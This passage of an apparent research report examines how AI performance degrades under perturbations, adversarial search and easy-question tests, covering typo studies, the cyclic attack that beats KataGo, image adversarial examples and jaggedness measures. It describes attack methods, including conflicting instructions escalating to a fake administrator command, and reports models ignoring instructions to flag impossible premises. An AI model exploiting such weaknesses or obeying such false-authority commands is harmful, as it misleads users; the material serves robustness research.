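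Writing out the reasoning helped only a little. Typos, missing words and extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 2.79 percentage points without written reasoning and 2.38 points with it, although the reasoning raised its accuracy overall.

### Making the changes stronger

Researchers have to apply the same kind of change at several strengths to measure how steeply performance falls. A drop measured at only one strength doesn't show whether the decline is gradual or abrupt, just as results from only an easy and a hard setting don't show what happens in between.

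Typos make this easy, because researchers can choose how many words to misspell. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models of seven to nine billion parameters this way. One method swaps two neighbouring letters in a chosen share of the words, which turns "problem" into "porblem". The table gives the four models' average accuracy on GSM8K and on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages.

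| Share of words misspelled | GSM8K | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 86% |
| 5% | 55% | 82% |
| 10% | 44% | 79% |
| 20% | 23% | 69% |
| 30% | 11% | 62% |

Neither column shows a cliff. On GSM8K, each additional 5% of misspelled words cut the remaining success rate by roughly 20% to 30%, which is close to the curve a constant error rate would produce. The losses were severe, but they began with the first few typos, so there was early warning. Adding filler such as "um" or "you know" had almost no effect at any strength.

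Some of these typos changed the problem itself. If a typo turns 14 into 41, a model that correctly solves the new problem will be marked wrong. In a sample of questions that models had answered correctly before the change, 77% of answers became wrong when the typo affected a number, compared with 33% otherwise. The GSM8K column therefore overstates the effect of misspelled words.

This may also help explain why two results for GPT-5.4 differ so much. The model lost only 3% on the scrambled competition problems, but Zhu and colleagues found that typing errors in 10% of the words lowered its score by 9.3 percentage points without reasoning and 14.7 with it. The scrambled text still contained all the information, along with instructions for restoring it. But when a number is mistyped, nothing shows that it is wrong, so reasoning can't recover the original. The comparison is rough because the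 two tests used different questions, and the typo test had only 100 from each of four collections.

Other kinds of change produced less regular curves. As Romanou and colleagues added typos, the accuracy of two large open-weight models fell fairly steadily. Extra spaces and blank lines made little difference, but accuracy dropped more sharply once there were many quotation marks. Combining changes usually reduced accuracy more than making one, and on one test some pairs lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to 45%.

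### The severity ladder

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) tested seven kinds of change, at five levels of severity, on the 100 school maths problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues had used. For most kinds, the level depended on how much of the text had actually changed. Six kinds kept the correct answer: paraphrasing, typing noise, new formatting, irrelevant sentences, extra background and conflicting instructions. The seventh made the question unanswerable, so the model should point out the problem instead of giving a number. Automatic checks accepted 4,473 altered questions.

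Averaged over all seven kinds, accuracy declined gently up to level 4 and then collapsed:

| Model | Original questions | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89% | 41% |
| Phi-4-mini | 72% | 41% |

Some models fell earlier, while the average was still declining gently. Golsefid defines a model's collapse point as the first level at which its accuracy is below 80% of its starting value. GPT-4o mini reached that point at level 1 with irrelevant sentences and at level 3 with extra background. Phi-4-mini reached it at level 2 with typing noise. The two stronger models never reached it with any of the five kinds of change that affected only the wording, layout or background. Golsefid's definition, like Utsho and colleagues' definition of collapse, doesn't measure how steep the fall was.

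Much of the collapse at level 5 comes from questions with an impossible premise. A similar change to the notebook problem might have Maya go shopping on 31 February. The arithmetic in such questions still works, and the models usually did it without mentioning the impossible premise. Three of the four identified the impossibility in only 7% or 8% of cases. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at ordinary maths, did so in 47%. The prompt had told all four to explain why a question couldn't be answered if its premise was false or impossible, so simply giving a number went against their instructions.

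This is a serious failure, but it isn't evidence of a capability cliff, because the unanswerable questions don't form a scale. Level 1 leaves out necessary information, level 2 cites invented evidence, level 3 asks for something nobody can know yet, level 4 mentions something that doesn't exist, and level 5 has the impossible premise. Golsefid acknowledges that the levels are different types of question rather than increasing amounts of one change. The models recognised missing information in 92% to 95% of cases, so they could decline to answer when they noticed a reason to. Their uneven results across the question types look more like a jagged frontier than a cliff.

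Unanswerable questions are also a different task. The right response is an objection, which another language model judges, whereas the other six kinds of change call for a number, which a program compares with the known answer. The size of the fall in the combined average therefore depends on the mix of questions. If o4-mini had kept its original accuracy on everything else at level 5, impossible premises in just over a third of the questions would be enough to bring its average down to 65%.

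Conflicting instructions are a better place to look for a cliff, because the correct answer stays the same and the levels have a clear order, from a mild suggestion to a command supposedly from an administrator. The two stronger models stayed above 80% of their starting accuracy until the last level, while Phi-4-mini fell below 80% at level 4 and GPT-4o mini at level 2. But the steps may not be equal, since a false claim of authority could be a much bigger change than a more forceful suggestion. A clearer test would use one kind of false instruction and strengthen it in many small steps.

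## Searching deliberately for failures

Perturbation tests measure how often a model fails when its input is changed in a particular way. In an adversarial search, testers keep trying inputs until they find one that makes the model fail, often using each attempt to guide the next.

Suppose a system fails on one input in a million. A random test of 10,000 inputs has a 99% chance of missing the problem, while a good search may find it quickly. Finding one failure shows that it exists, and sometimes that it lies very close to a success, but not how common such failures are. How often people encounter it depends on who chooses the inputs, because someone who knows about the failure may be able to cause it repeatedly even if ordinary users may never come across it.

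### Image changes too small to see

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could make a neural network misclassify a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues later produced the best-known example by adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, which a network then labelled a gibbon with over 99% confidence.

Their explanation was that many tiny changes can add up. A simplified classifier might multiply each of an image's n colour values by a weight and add up the results, with a positive total meaning "panda". An attacker raises each value by a small amount ε if its weight is positive and lowers it by ε if its weight is negative, so every change increases the total. If m is the average size of a weight, the total rises by ε × n × m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving the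 total by only ε × √n × m if the weights are all similar in size.

A 224-by-224-pixel image with three colour values per pixel has 150,528 values. If m is 0.01 and ε is 0.004, about one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale, the attacker's pattern moves the total by about 6, while random noise moves it by about 0.016. If the total is the logarithm of the odds that the image shows a panda, a total of 3 means 95% confidence that it does. The attacker can lower the total to −3, which means 95% confidence that the image is not a panda, while random noise leaves the original confidence almost unchanged.

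The attacker's pattern is √n, or about 388, times as effective as the noise, and this advantage grows with image size. Real networks are more complicated, but they often behave roughly like this sum when the changes are very small. A tester who added random noise to a million photographs could therefore conclude that a classifier was robust and miss a failure one brightness step away.

Defences have tended to stop only the attacks they were designed for. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of such defences, describes how training on altered images countered attacks that changed the image in a single step. Attackers then changed images in several steps instead. Researchers responded with another defence, which attackers also broke.

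### Beating a superhuman Go program

Image classifiers don't consistently outperform people, so their failures might just reflect limited ability. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for similar failures in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

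Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It learned only from its own moves, so training pushed it to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. These wins could be dismissed as a technicality. The researchers stopped the attack completely by adding a simple rule about when KataGo may pass, then trained another adversary against the patched program.

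The new adversary found a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. This "cyclic" attack won all 1,048 games against the patched program playing without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched program searching with 4,096 visits.

The adversary was otherwise a poor player. A Go novice on the team beat it, and it ranked at about a beginner's level after more than 2,300 games on a public server. A novice can beat the adversary, which beats KataGo, which beats the best human players. This is strong evidence that the adversary wins by exploiting a particular weakness rather than by playing better Go.

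KataGo's confidence gave almost no warning of the loss. For most of the game, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring of stones.

More search helped, but only gradually. The adversary still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 72% of 50 games when it used ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. In five games that KataGo lost, the researchers went back to its last chance to win and gave it a billion visits, but it chose a losing move every time.

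A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the game records and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, so the weakness is not confined to KataGo.

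### What the Go result shows about strong systems

Go should be a favourable case for robustness. KataGo plays far better than people, its opponents can make only legal moves, and it trained against an opponent that was trying to win. If that training still left a weakness that a beginner-level player can exploit, high average performance is poor evidence that a system has no such weaknesses.

The result is weaker evidence about how common these weaknesses are. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Ordinary opponents rarely set up the positions the attack needs. People had used KataGo since 2019 to play against and to analyse games, and the researchers knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before. Someone using it to analyse normal games could reasonably have continued to trust it, but its years of successful use did not protect it once people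 had learned the attack.

KataGo plays Go at a superhuman level but loses almost every game when an opponent steers it into unfamiliar positions. This suggests a capability cliff, but the experiment doesn't measure how KataGo's play changes as positions gradually become less familiar.

### Attempts to fix the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using cyclic positions as the starting point for 0.08% of its training games. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against a later network that used only 32 visits. But after more training against the improved networks, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

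In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on newer networks and tried two others. One alternated between training the adversary and the defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, with a transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that this local processing might cause the weakness. The table also includes a result from *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the work.

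| Defence | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions, December 2023 network | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network | Same attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Training on more attack positions, May 2024 network | Another cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final adversary from the process | 65,536 | 42% |
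| Same defended network | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Same defended network | Same separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Adapted cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, but none stopped adversaries trained specifically against them. After nine rounds of training against adversaries, the defended network beat all of them but still often lost to new versions of the same attack. People see little difference between these versions and find them about equally easy to defend against. The transformer result rules out convolutional networks as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, in which a program plays only against itself.

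They also found a "gift attack", in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating an earlier board position. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well when KataGo searched more. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explained that the exact form of this rule almost never affects the right move, and that similar shapes are harmless in many ordinary games. As with the puzzle model that failed on nearly finished boards, the likely cause is that KataGo had seen too few examples in which the detail mattered.

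Some results are encouraging. Defending against a fixed attack took little computing power, and in the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. They also cite a design combining convolutional and transformer layers that handled a set of known cyclic positions better, though it remained vulnerable.

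All these win rates are for older networks. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, training to correct particular blind spots continued through 2025. KataGo switched its main training run to stronger transformer networks in August 2026. Switching to transformers alone may not remove the weakness, since Tseng's transformer had it too.

### Searching for harder questions about code

Researchers can also search for variants of test questions that a language model gets wrong. *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) introduced SWE-FLUX, a set of 480 questions about what happens when real Python programs run, such as how many times a loop repeats or what value a variable has at a certain line. Models can read all the code but can't run it. The correct answers come from running the program and recording what it does.

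The best model, GPT-5.4, answered 37.7% of the questions correctly. The researchers selected 58 of these correct answers and had a language model propose new inputs for the programs, aiming for unusual cases and different paths through the code. They ran each program with its new input to get the new correct answer, then asked GPT-5.4 the question. If the model was still right, the search could use what had changed in the program's behaviour to propose another input. It stopped when GPT-5.4 got a question wrong or the allowed attempts ran out.

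This produced valid variants of 52 questions, and GPT-5.4 failed on 33 of them. Its reported score fell from 58 out of 58 to 25 out of 58, or 43.1%. The 25 appears to include the six questions without a valid variant, since GPT-5.4 answered only 19 of the 52 variants correctly. On the variants alone, its score would be about 37%.

### How selection exaggerates the fall

Two kinds of selection make this drop hard to interpret. The researchers started only with questions GPT-5.4 had answered correctly, which guarantees an original score of 100%, and they kept searching until they found a wrong answer.

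Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of all versions of every question, including the originals. Testers who keep only the originals it got right record a starting score of 100%. If they then try one random variant of each, the score falls to 80%. If they try up to four variants and stop at the first mistake, the model gets through all four on only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the questions. The model's ability is the same in all three cases. The apparent collapse comes entirely from selecting originals the model got right and then searching for variants it gets wrong.

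The variants found by the search also lowered the scores of two models that had not guided it. On the same 58 questions, Gemma 4 31B fell from 48.3% to 24.1% and GPT-OSS-20B from 46.6% to 24.1%. The variants' difficulty is therefore not just a result of selecting for GPT-5.4's mistakes.

However, the 58 originals were unusually easy for these models too. Gemma had scored 19.2% on the whole benchmark and GPT-OSS 20.6%, so their scores on the variants were still slightly above their usual level. Part of the drop may therefore be a return to normal difficulty. A new input can also make a program run through more steps, and the scoring requires the whole answer to match. The search found questions that are harder for several models, but this does not establish that their skills are brittle. A fairer comparison would include random valid variants of the same questions, whether or not GPT-5.4 got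 them wrong.

### New numbers without a search for mistakes

In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) avoided the second kind of selection by keeping every variant that passed their checks, including those that models answered correctly. Despite the word "attacks" in the title, they were not searching for failures.

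In one original question, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. The variant changes these to 30 friends and a fifth as many, for a total of 36. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, worked out the formula and proposed the new numbers and wording. A program then applied the edits and calculated the new answer. The numbers stayed small so that harder arithmetic would be less likely to explain any drop in accuracy.

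The researchers started with questions that GPT-OSS-120B had answered correctly. They used three collections of school maths problems: GSM8K, MAWPS and MultiArith. The problems in MAWPS and MultiArith are mostly shorter and more regular than those in GSM8K.

| Model | GSM8K originals, all | GSM8K variants | MAWPS variants | MultiArith variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 88% | 99% | 100% |
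| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 83% | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81% | 74% | 98% | 98% |

Barker and colleagues report drops on GSM8K of 12.2 points for GPT-OSS, 19.4 for DeepSeek-R1 and 25.8 for Gemma, all measured from 100%. That baseline is correct only for GPT-OSS, because the other two models may have got some of the original questions wrong. Gemma got 1,627 of the 2,000 original questions right, so it can't have scored above 86% on the 1,885 that GPT-OSS got right. If the questions that passed the checks were typical of those 1,885, Gemma's real drop was at most about 12 points. The same calculation gives at most about 7 points for DeepSeek-R1.

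Part of GPT-OSS's own drop also comes from selection, since its score on the variants was only about 6 points below its score on all the originals. Flawed variants may also have contributed, as may answers that the scoring program couldn't read. Only 732 of the 1,885 GSM8K questions produced variants that passed the checks, mainly because longer problems often mention the same quantity in several places, and every mention has to change.

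On MAWPS and MultiArith, more than 93% of the selected questions produced usable variants, and no model scored below 96% on them. Changing the numbers in short, regular problems hardly affected these models.

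## Uneven skills and failures on easy tasks

Most of the tests so far looked at one skill at a time, but some of the most surprising failures only stand out when skills are compared, as when a model that solves competition maths problems miscounts the mugs in a photograph. Researchers have to put scores on a common scale before comparing them, because 41% may be an excellent score on one test and a terrible one on another.

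### Measuring skills against people

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed a scale based on human performance. For each test, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. The result is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the human average. They cut off z-scores at a limit, such as 3 and −3, so that one vastly superhuman skill doesn't swamp the rest. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores:

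J = √[(1/N) Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²]

Here N is the number of tests, zᵢ is the z-score on one of them and z̄ is the average z-score.

A worked example uses the AIME maths competition and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples.

| | AIME 2025 (out of 15) | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 64.2% |
| Human standard deviation | 3.5 | 22.8 points |
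| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 41% (z = −1.02) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 (z = 2.29) | 75% (z = 0.47) |

With only two tests, J is half the gap between a model's z-scores. J was 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. The average z-score rose from 0.49 to 1.38, so the newer model was better as well as more even.

An index of zero means a model is equally far above or below people on every test, so a model that is equally bad at everything counts as perfectly smooth. The index also doesn't measure how abruptly a skill ends. Gemini 2.5 Pro could have reached 41% by solving all the easier puzzles and none of the harder ones, or by getting gradually worse as the puzzles got harder.

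Morris and colleagues call jaggedness an "inherently anthropocentric" concept. People are uneven too, and a model with the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as people would have an index of zero. A model's index would change if people got better at visual puzzles, even if the model stayed the same.

Human scores may also be a poor guide to what a model's score means. The University of Sydney (2026) gives the example of the bar exam. A person who passes has usually acquired the understanding that legal practice requires, but a model that passes has only shown that it can answer the exam's questions. A person and a model with equal z-scores can therefore have very different abilities on related work.

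### How the tests and the yardstick change the index

The index depends heavily on which tests it includes. Suppose an evaluator replaces the single maths test with three similar ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has a z-score of 1.99 on each. Its index falls from 1.50 to 1.30. With nine maths tests and one set of puzzles, it falls to 0.90, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's in the original example, although the model hasn't changed.

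Morris and colleagues suggest choosing tests that cover the main human cognitive abilities, practical skills such as writing and coding, or the tasks that people give to AI. Psychologists' lists of cognitive abilities have a manageable ten to twenty categories, but good scores on them may not carry over to real work. Lists of practical skills are easier for users to interpret, but one European list has about 14,000 entries. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes the cognitive approach, with ten areas, and reports that models were strong on knowledge but had severe deficits in storing long-term memories. A profile made up of maths and puzzles would miss that weakness.

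The choice of people to compare the models with matters as much. In the worked example, the maths scores come from people who took the AIME, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, while the puzzle scores represent people in general. If typical adults averaged one correct AIME answer with a standard deviation of one, both Gemini models would reach the limit of 3 in maths, and their indexes would be 2.01 and 1.26.

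*CogBattery* (2026) compares language models with people on 13 cognitive tasks, but no single group of people had taken all of them. When the human scores come from different groups, some of a model's apparent unevenness may be due to differences between the groups. Using the same people for every test would solve this problem, but such data are scarce.

The z-score is also undefined when every person is right, because the human standard deviation is then zero. *Children's Intelligence Tests Pose Challenges for MLLMs?* (2026) tested people aged 20 to 25 on twelve simple visual tasks at three levels of difficulty, and every participant was right in 25 of the 36 combinations. If an evaluator assigns the lower limit of −3 in these cases, a model that is right 99% of the time gets the same score as one that is always wrong. The index is therefore least informative on the tasks where people find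 AI failures most surprising.

Tests also have a maximum score. A perfect model would have a z-score of 2.50 on the AIME and 1.57 on the puzzles, so its index would be 0.47 rather than zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro could gain at most 0.51 in maths but 2.59 on the puzzles. Any large improvement was therefore almost certain to lower its index, and part of the fall from 1.50 to 0.91 may reflect how little its maths score could rise.

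Even without these problems, one standard deviation isn't a fixed amount of ability. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes this point about IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase as going from 85 to 100. The index can rank profiles by how unusual they are compared with people's, but a value of 1.50 doesn't mean a model's abilities are three times as uneven as those of a model with 0.50.

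### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues tested more directly whether models could answer easy questions every time, and did not convert the scores to a human scale.

The researchers collected leading models' mistakes from social media and sorted them by the skill involved. They then wrote new questions that each tested one skill. One shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Each question also had to have "shock value", meaning a wrong answer would seem absurd coming from a model that can do much harder things.

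The exam's 544 questions cover 20 skills. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 combine text with an image and 228 are text only. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, which had no access to web search or code.

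In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) reports that the top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be consistent. To be counted as consistent on a family of four questions, a model must get all 16 answers right over four attempts at each question. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, 92.4%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

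Requiring all 16 answers in a family to be correct will lower almost any score. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on single tries. If its errors had been scattered at random, it would have got all 16 answers right in about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). It did so in 92.4%, which means that its errors were concentrated in a few families. It made about 0.35 errors per 16 answers, but only 7.6% of families failed, so a failed family contained between four and five wrong answers on average.

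The model therefore answers most of these easy questions quite reliably, but a small number carry a risk of error each time they are asked. This pattern is better than scattered errors, provided users can tell which questions are risky.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested longer tasks and also found that most of the inconsistency between runs came from a minority of them. Researchers ran a Sonnet model from Anthropic five times on each of 87 tasks. It passed 24 of them at least once but only 12 every time. On the median task, its score hardly changed between runs.

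The exam is good evidence that the best models are inconsistent on easy questions, but it doesn't show that people are more consistent. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters had answered each original question correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The top five models scored 96% to 98%, although the comparison is rough because their figures also include the variants. The raters also didn't have to meet the 16-answer rule. If errors were randomly scattered, a person who is right 90.8% of the time would get all 16 answers right only 21% of the time.

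### Why the exam can't estimate everyday error rates

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong. Each model answered every candidate question four times, so one wrong answer in 20 was enough to keep a question.

A filter like this strongly favours questions that models get wrong more often. Suppose that models get one kind of easy question wrong once in 1,000 answers and another kind once in 50. A question of the first kind has a 2% chance of passing the filter, while one of the second kind has a 33% chance. The ratio of the second kind to the first would then be about 17 times as high in the exam as in the original pool.

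The top models therefore probably have lower error rates on easy questions in general than the 2% to 4% they had on single tries at the exam. They could still make more mistakes in everyday use if people's photographs and requests are less clear than the exam's.

The filter does less to distort comparisons between the leading models, because GPT-6.2 Astra and the Gemini 4 models weren't among the five models that Kelly and colleagues used to choose the questions. In the search for harder questions about code, by contrast, testers selected variants because GPT-5.4 had got them wrong.

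### Whether skills are becoming more even

The fall in Gemini's index is weak evidence of a trend because it comes from two tests and one pair of models. Morris and colleagues present it as an illustration and leave proper measurement to later research.

Models have also improved on tasks that were surprisingly hard for them. In early 2025, Salesforce tested successive OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to o3-mini, on a collection of easy puzzles called SIMPLE. Scores rose by about 30% when reasoning models arrived, though they remained lower than on other school-level tests. Newer models often solve easy questions that models failed a year earlier, but this doesn't show that their skills have become more even overall, because their strongest skills were improving too.

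Models also tend to improve at many things together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single dimension, which it calls general capability, accounted for about half of the variation in many models' benchmark scores. In a later analysis of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 within categories and 0.68 across them, so a model that ranks high in one area usually ranks high in others.

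Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations even where current models have different strengths. Correlations also measure whether the same models rank higher on different tests, not whether each model does equally well on them. If every model scored 40 points higher in maths than in vision, the two sets of scores would be perfectly correlated even though every model's skills were uneven.

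The first Epoch AI analysis also found a weaker second dimension. Models at one end were relatively good at working as agents but worse at vision and very advanced maths. The five models closest to that end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five closest to the other end were all from OpenAI. This dimension was only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's known emphasis on coding agents and suggests that developers' priorities shape what their models are good at.

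Larger models could improve everywhere and still be uneven. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of the problem, treats a larger system as better on average but not uniform in quality. The cases a system has learned can be pictured as points scattered at random along a line, with more errors in the wider gaps between them. Doubling the number of points halves the average gap, but some gaps will still be several times wider than others. Users would see fewer failures but might find each one more surprising.

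### Training on what is easy to check

Many researchers suspect that unevenness comes from what developers train models to do. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a model attempts many problems, a program marks its answers, and training makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. This works well for maths and code, where a program can check the result. Morris and colleagues suggest that such training may increase jaggedness, but they didn't test the idea. *Jagged Intelligence*, a set of second-hand notes, reports that Andrej Karpathy holds a similar view and also attributes unevenness to what developers happen to include in the training data.

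Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, try to turn this idea into a mathematical theory. Each training step changes a model's internal numbers, and some skills respond to the change more than others. For each step, they calculate each skill's share of the total response, then add up these shares over training, giving larger steps more weight. They define jaggedness as the variance in improvement across skills, without comparing the model to people.

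According to Shu and Wei's main theorem, uneven shares of training guarantee uneven improvement, apart from a small error term. Their assumptions don't support this in general. If one skill gets twice as much training as another, but training is half as productive during the period devoted to the first skill, both improve by the same amount and jaggedness is zero. The conclusion does hold when one skill gets nearly all the training and another gets almost none. Shu and Wei also allow for skills that help each other, so that training one improves the other.

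The theory is still useful for the experiments it suggests. It predicts that a larger model with the same narrow training goal will still have uneven skills, and that adding a training goal for a neglected skill will improve that skill. Shu and Wei report no experiments of their own, but the experiments on small models gave some support to the second prediction, since changing the training data moved the point at which a model failed.

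But easy checking can't be the whole explanation. A program can check a count of the mugs in a photograph as easily as the answer to a maths problem, and Kelly and colleagues chose only questions with answers that can be marked objectively. If models count badly because of their training, developers probably gave them too little practice at counting objects in images, or the wrong kind.

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why benchmark scores rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability controls performance on tasks that look unrelated, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and scores rise together because developers are working on all of them at once. Current benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. A new test of an unusual skill could help distinguish them, but outsiders don't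 know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual.

### Limits of perception

In *Humanity's First Exam*, 73% of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, mostly of two kinds. Mistakes about position, direction or a path through an image made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects made up another 23%.

Perception accounts for so many errors partly because 58% of the questions include an image. But there were still about twice as many perceptual mistakes per image question as all other mistakes per text question. The gap in error rates between image and text questions must be at least that large, because models can also get image questions wrong for reasons unrelated to perception.

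If a model misses a detail when it first processes an image, its later reasoning starts from wrong information, which would explain why extra reasoning time helped less with images than with text. But the remaining 27% of errors weren't perceptual, so better vision alone wouldn't make these models reliable on easy tasks.

Limited perception and gaps in training are compatible explanations. A model may see badly because its design discards fine detail, or because its training rarely required that detail. The exam can't distinguish between these causes. If researchers retrained the same model on many more counting and position questions and its errors remained on new images, the design would be the more likely cause.

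### What developers choose to measure

Kelly and colleagues blame how models are evaluated. Most benchmarks measure whether a model can solve hard problems, often giving credit for a single success, so a developer can top a leaderboard without fixing occasional mistakes on easy ones. On this view, models are unreliable at simple tasks partly because few developers have measured that reliability and tried to improve it.

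The choice of which benchmarks to discuss and build can also make models look more uneven than they are. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them. People stop discussing tests that models have mastered, and new tests focus on tasks that models still fail. A reader who follows only current benchmarks will therefore keep seeing striking weaknesses, even if there are fewer of them each year.

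Future results on the exam may help show how much AI systems' abilities depend on what developers measure. Google has published 112 questions and kept the other 432 private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers. If scores rise on the private questions but not on other easy tasks, developers have probably improved just the skills the exam covers. Improvement on both would suggest that the systems have become more reliable more broadly.

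These explanations account more easily for a lasting weakness than for a model that gets the same question right on one try and wrong on the next. Research published by Anthropic divided the errors of reasoning models into a systematic part and an inconsistent part, and found that the inconsistent part made up a growing share as tasks got harder and reasoning got longer. If that pattern also holds for images, it would help explain the erratic answers about mugs and neon signs, since those questions are easy for people but still hard for the models.

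## Long realistic tasks and records of use

Researchers can make a puzzle harder one step at a time, but they can't do this with most paid work. A software bug, for example, may be hard to fix because the program is large, the customer described the fault badly, or the fault appears only occasionally. To look for cliffs in realistic work, some researchers give models long tasks and measure difficulty roughly by how long a skilled person needs to complete them. Others study records of what happened when people used AI for their own purposes.

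### Measuring difficulty in human time

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-known scale of this kind for the AI evaluator METR. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model works, and AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

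METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times, and a program marks the results. Finally, METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures:

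ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time a human takes to do the task. A higher α means a more capable agent, and a higher β means p falls faster each time t doubles. The 50% and 80% horizons are the values of t at which p is 50% and 80%.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon had been about an hour in March 2025. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

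METR needed the new tasks because the best models had become too capable for the old ones, which couldn't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

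### Gentler than compounding errors

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons shows how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. If every minute of human work carries the same small risk of a fatal error, as in the pⁿ model, the 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). At a cliff, the two horizons would be nearly equal.

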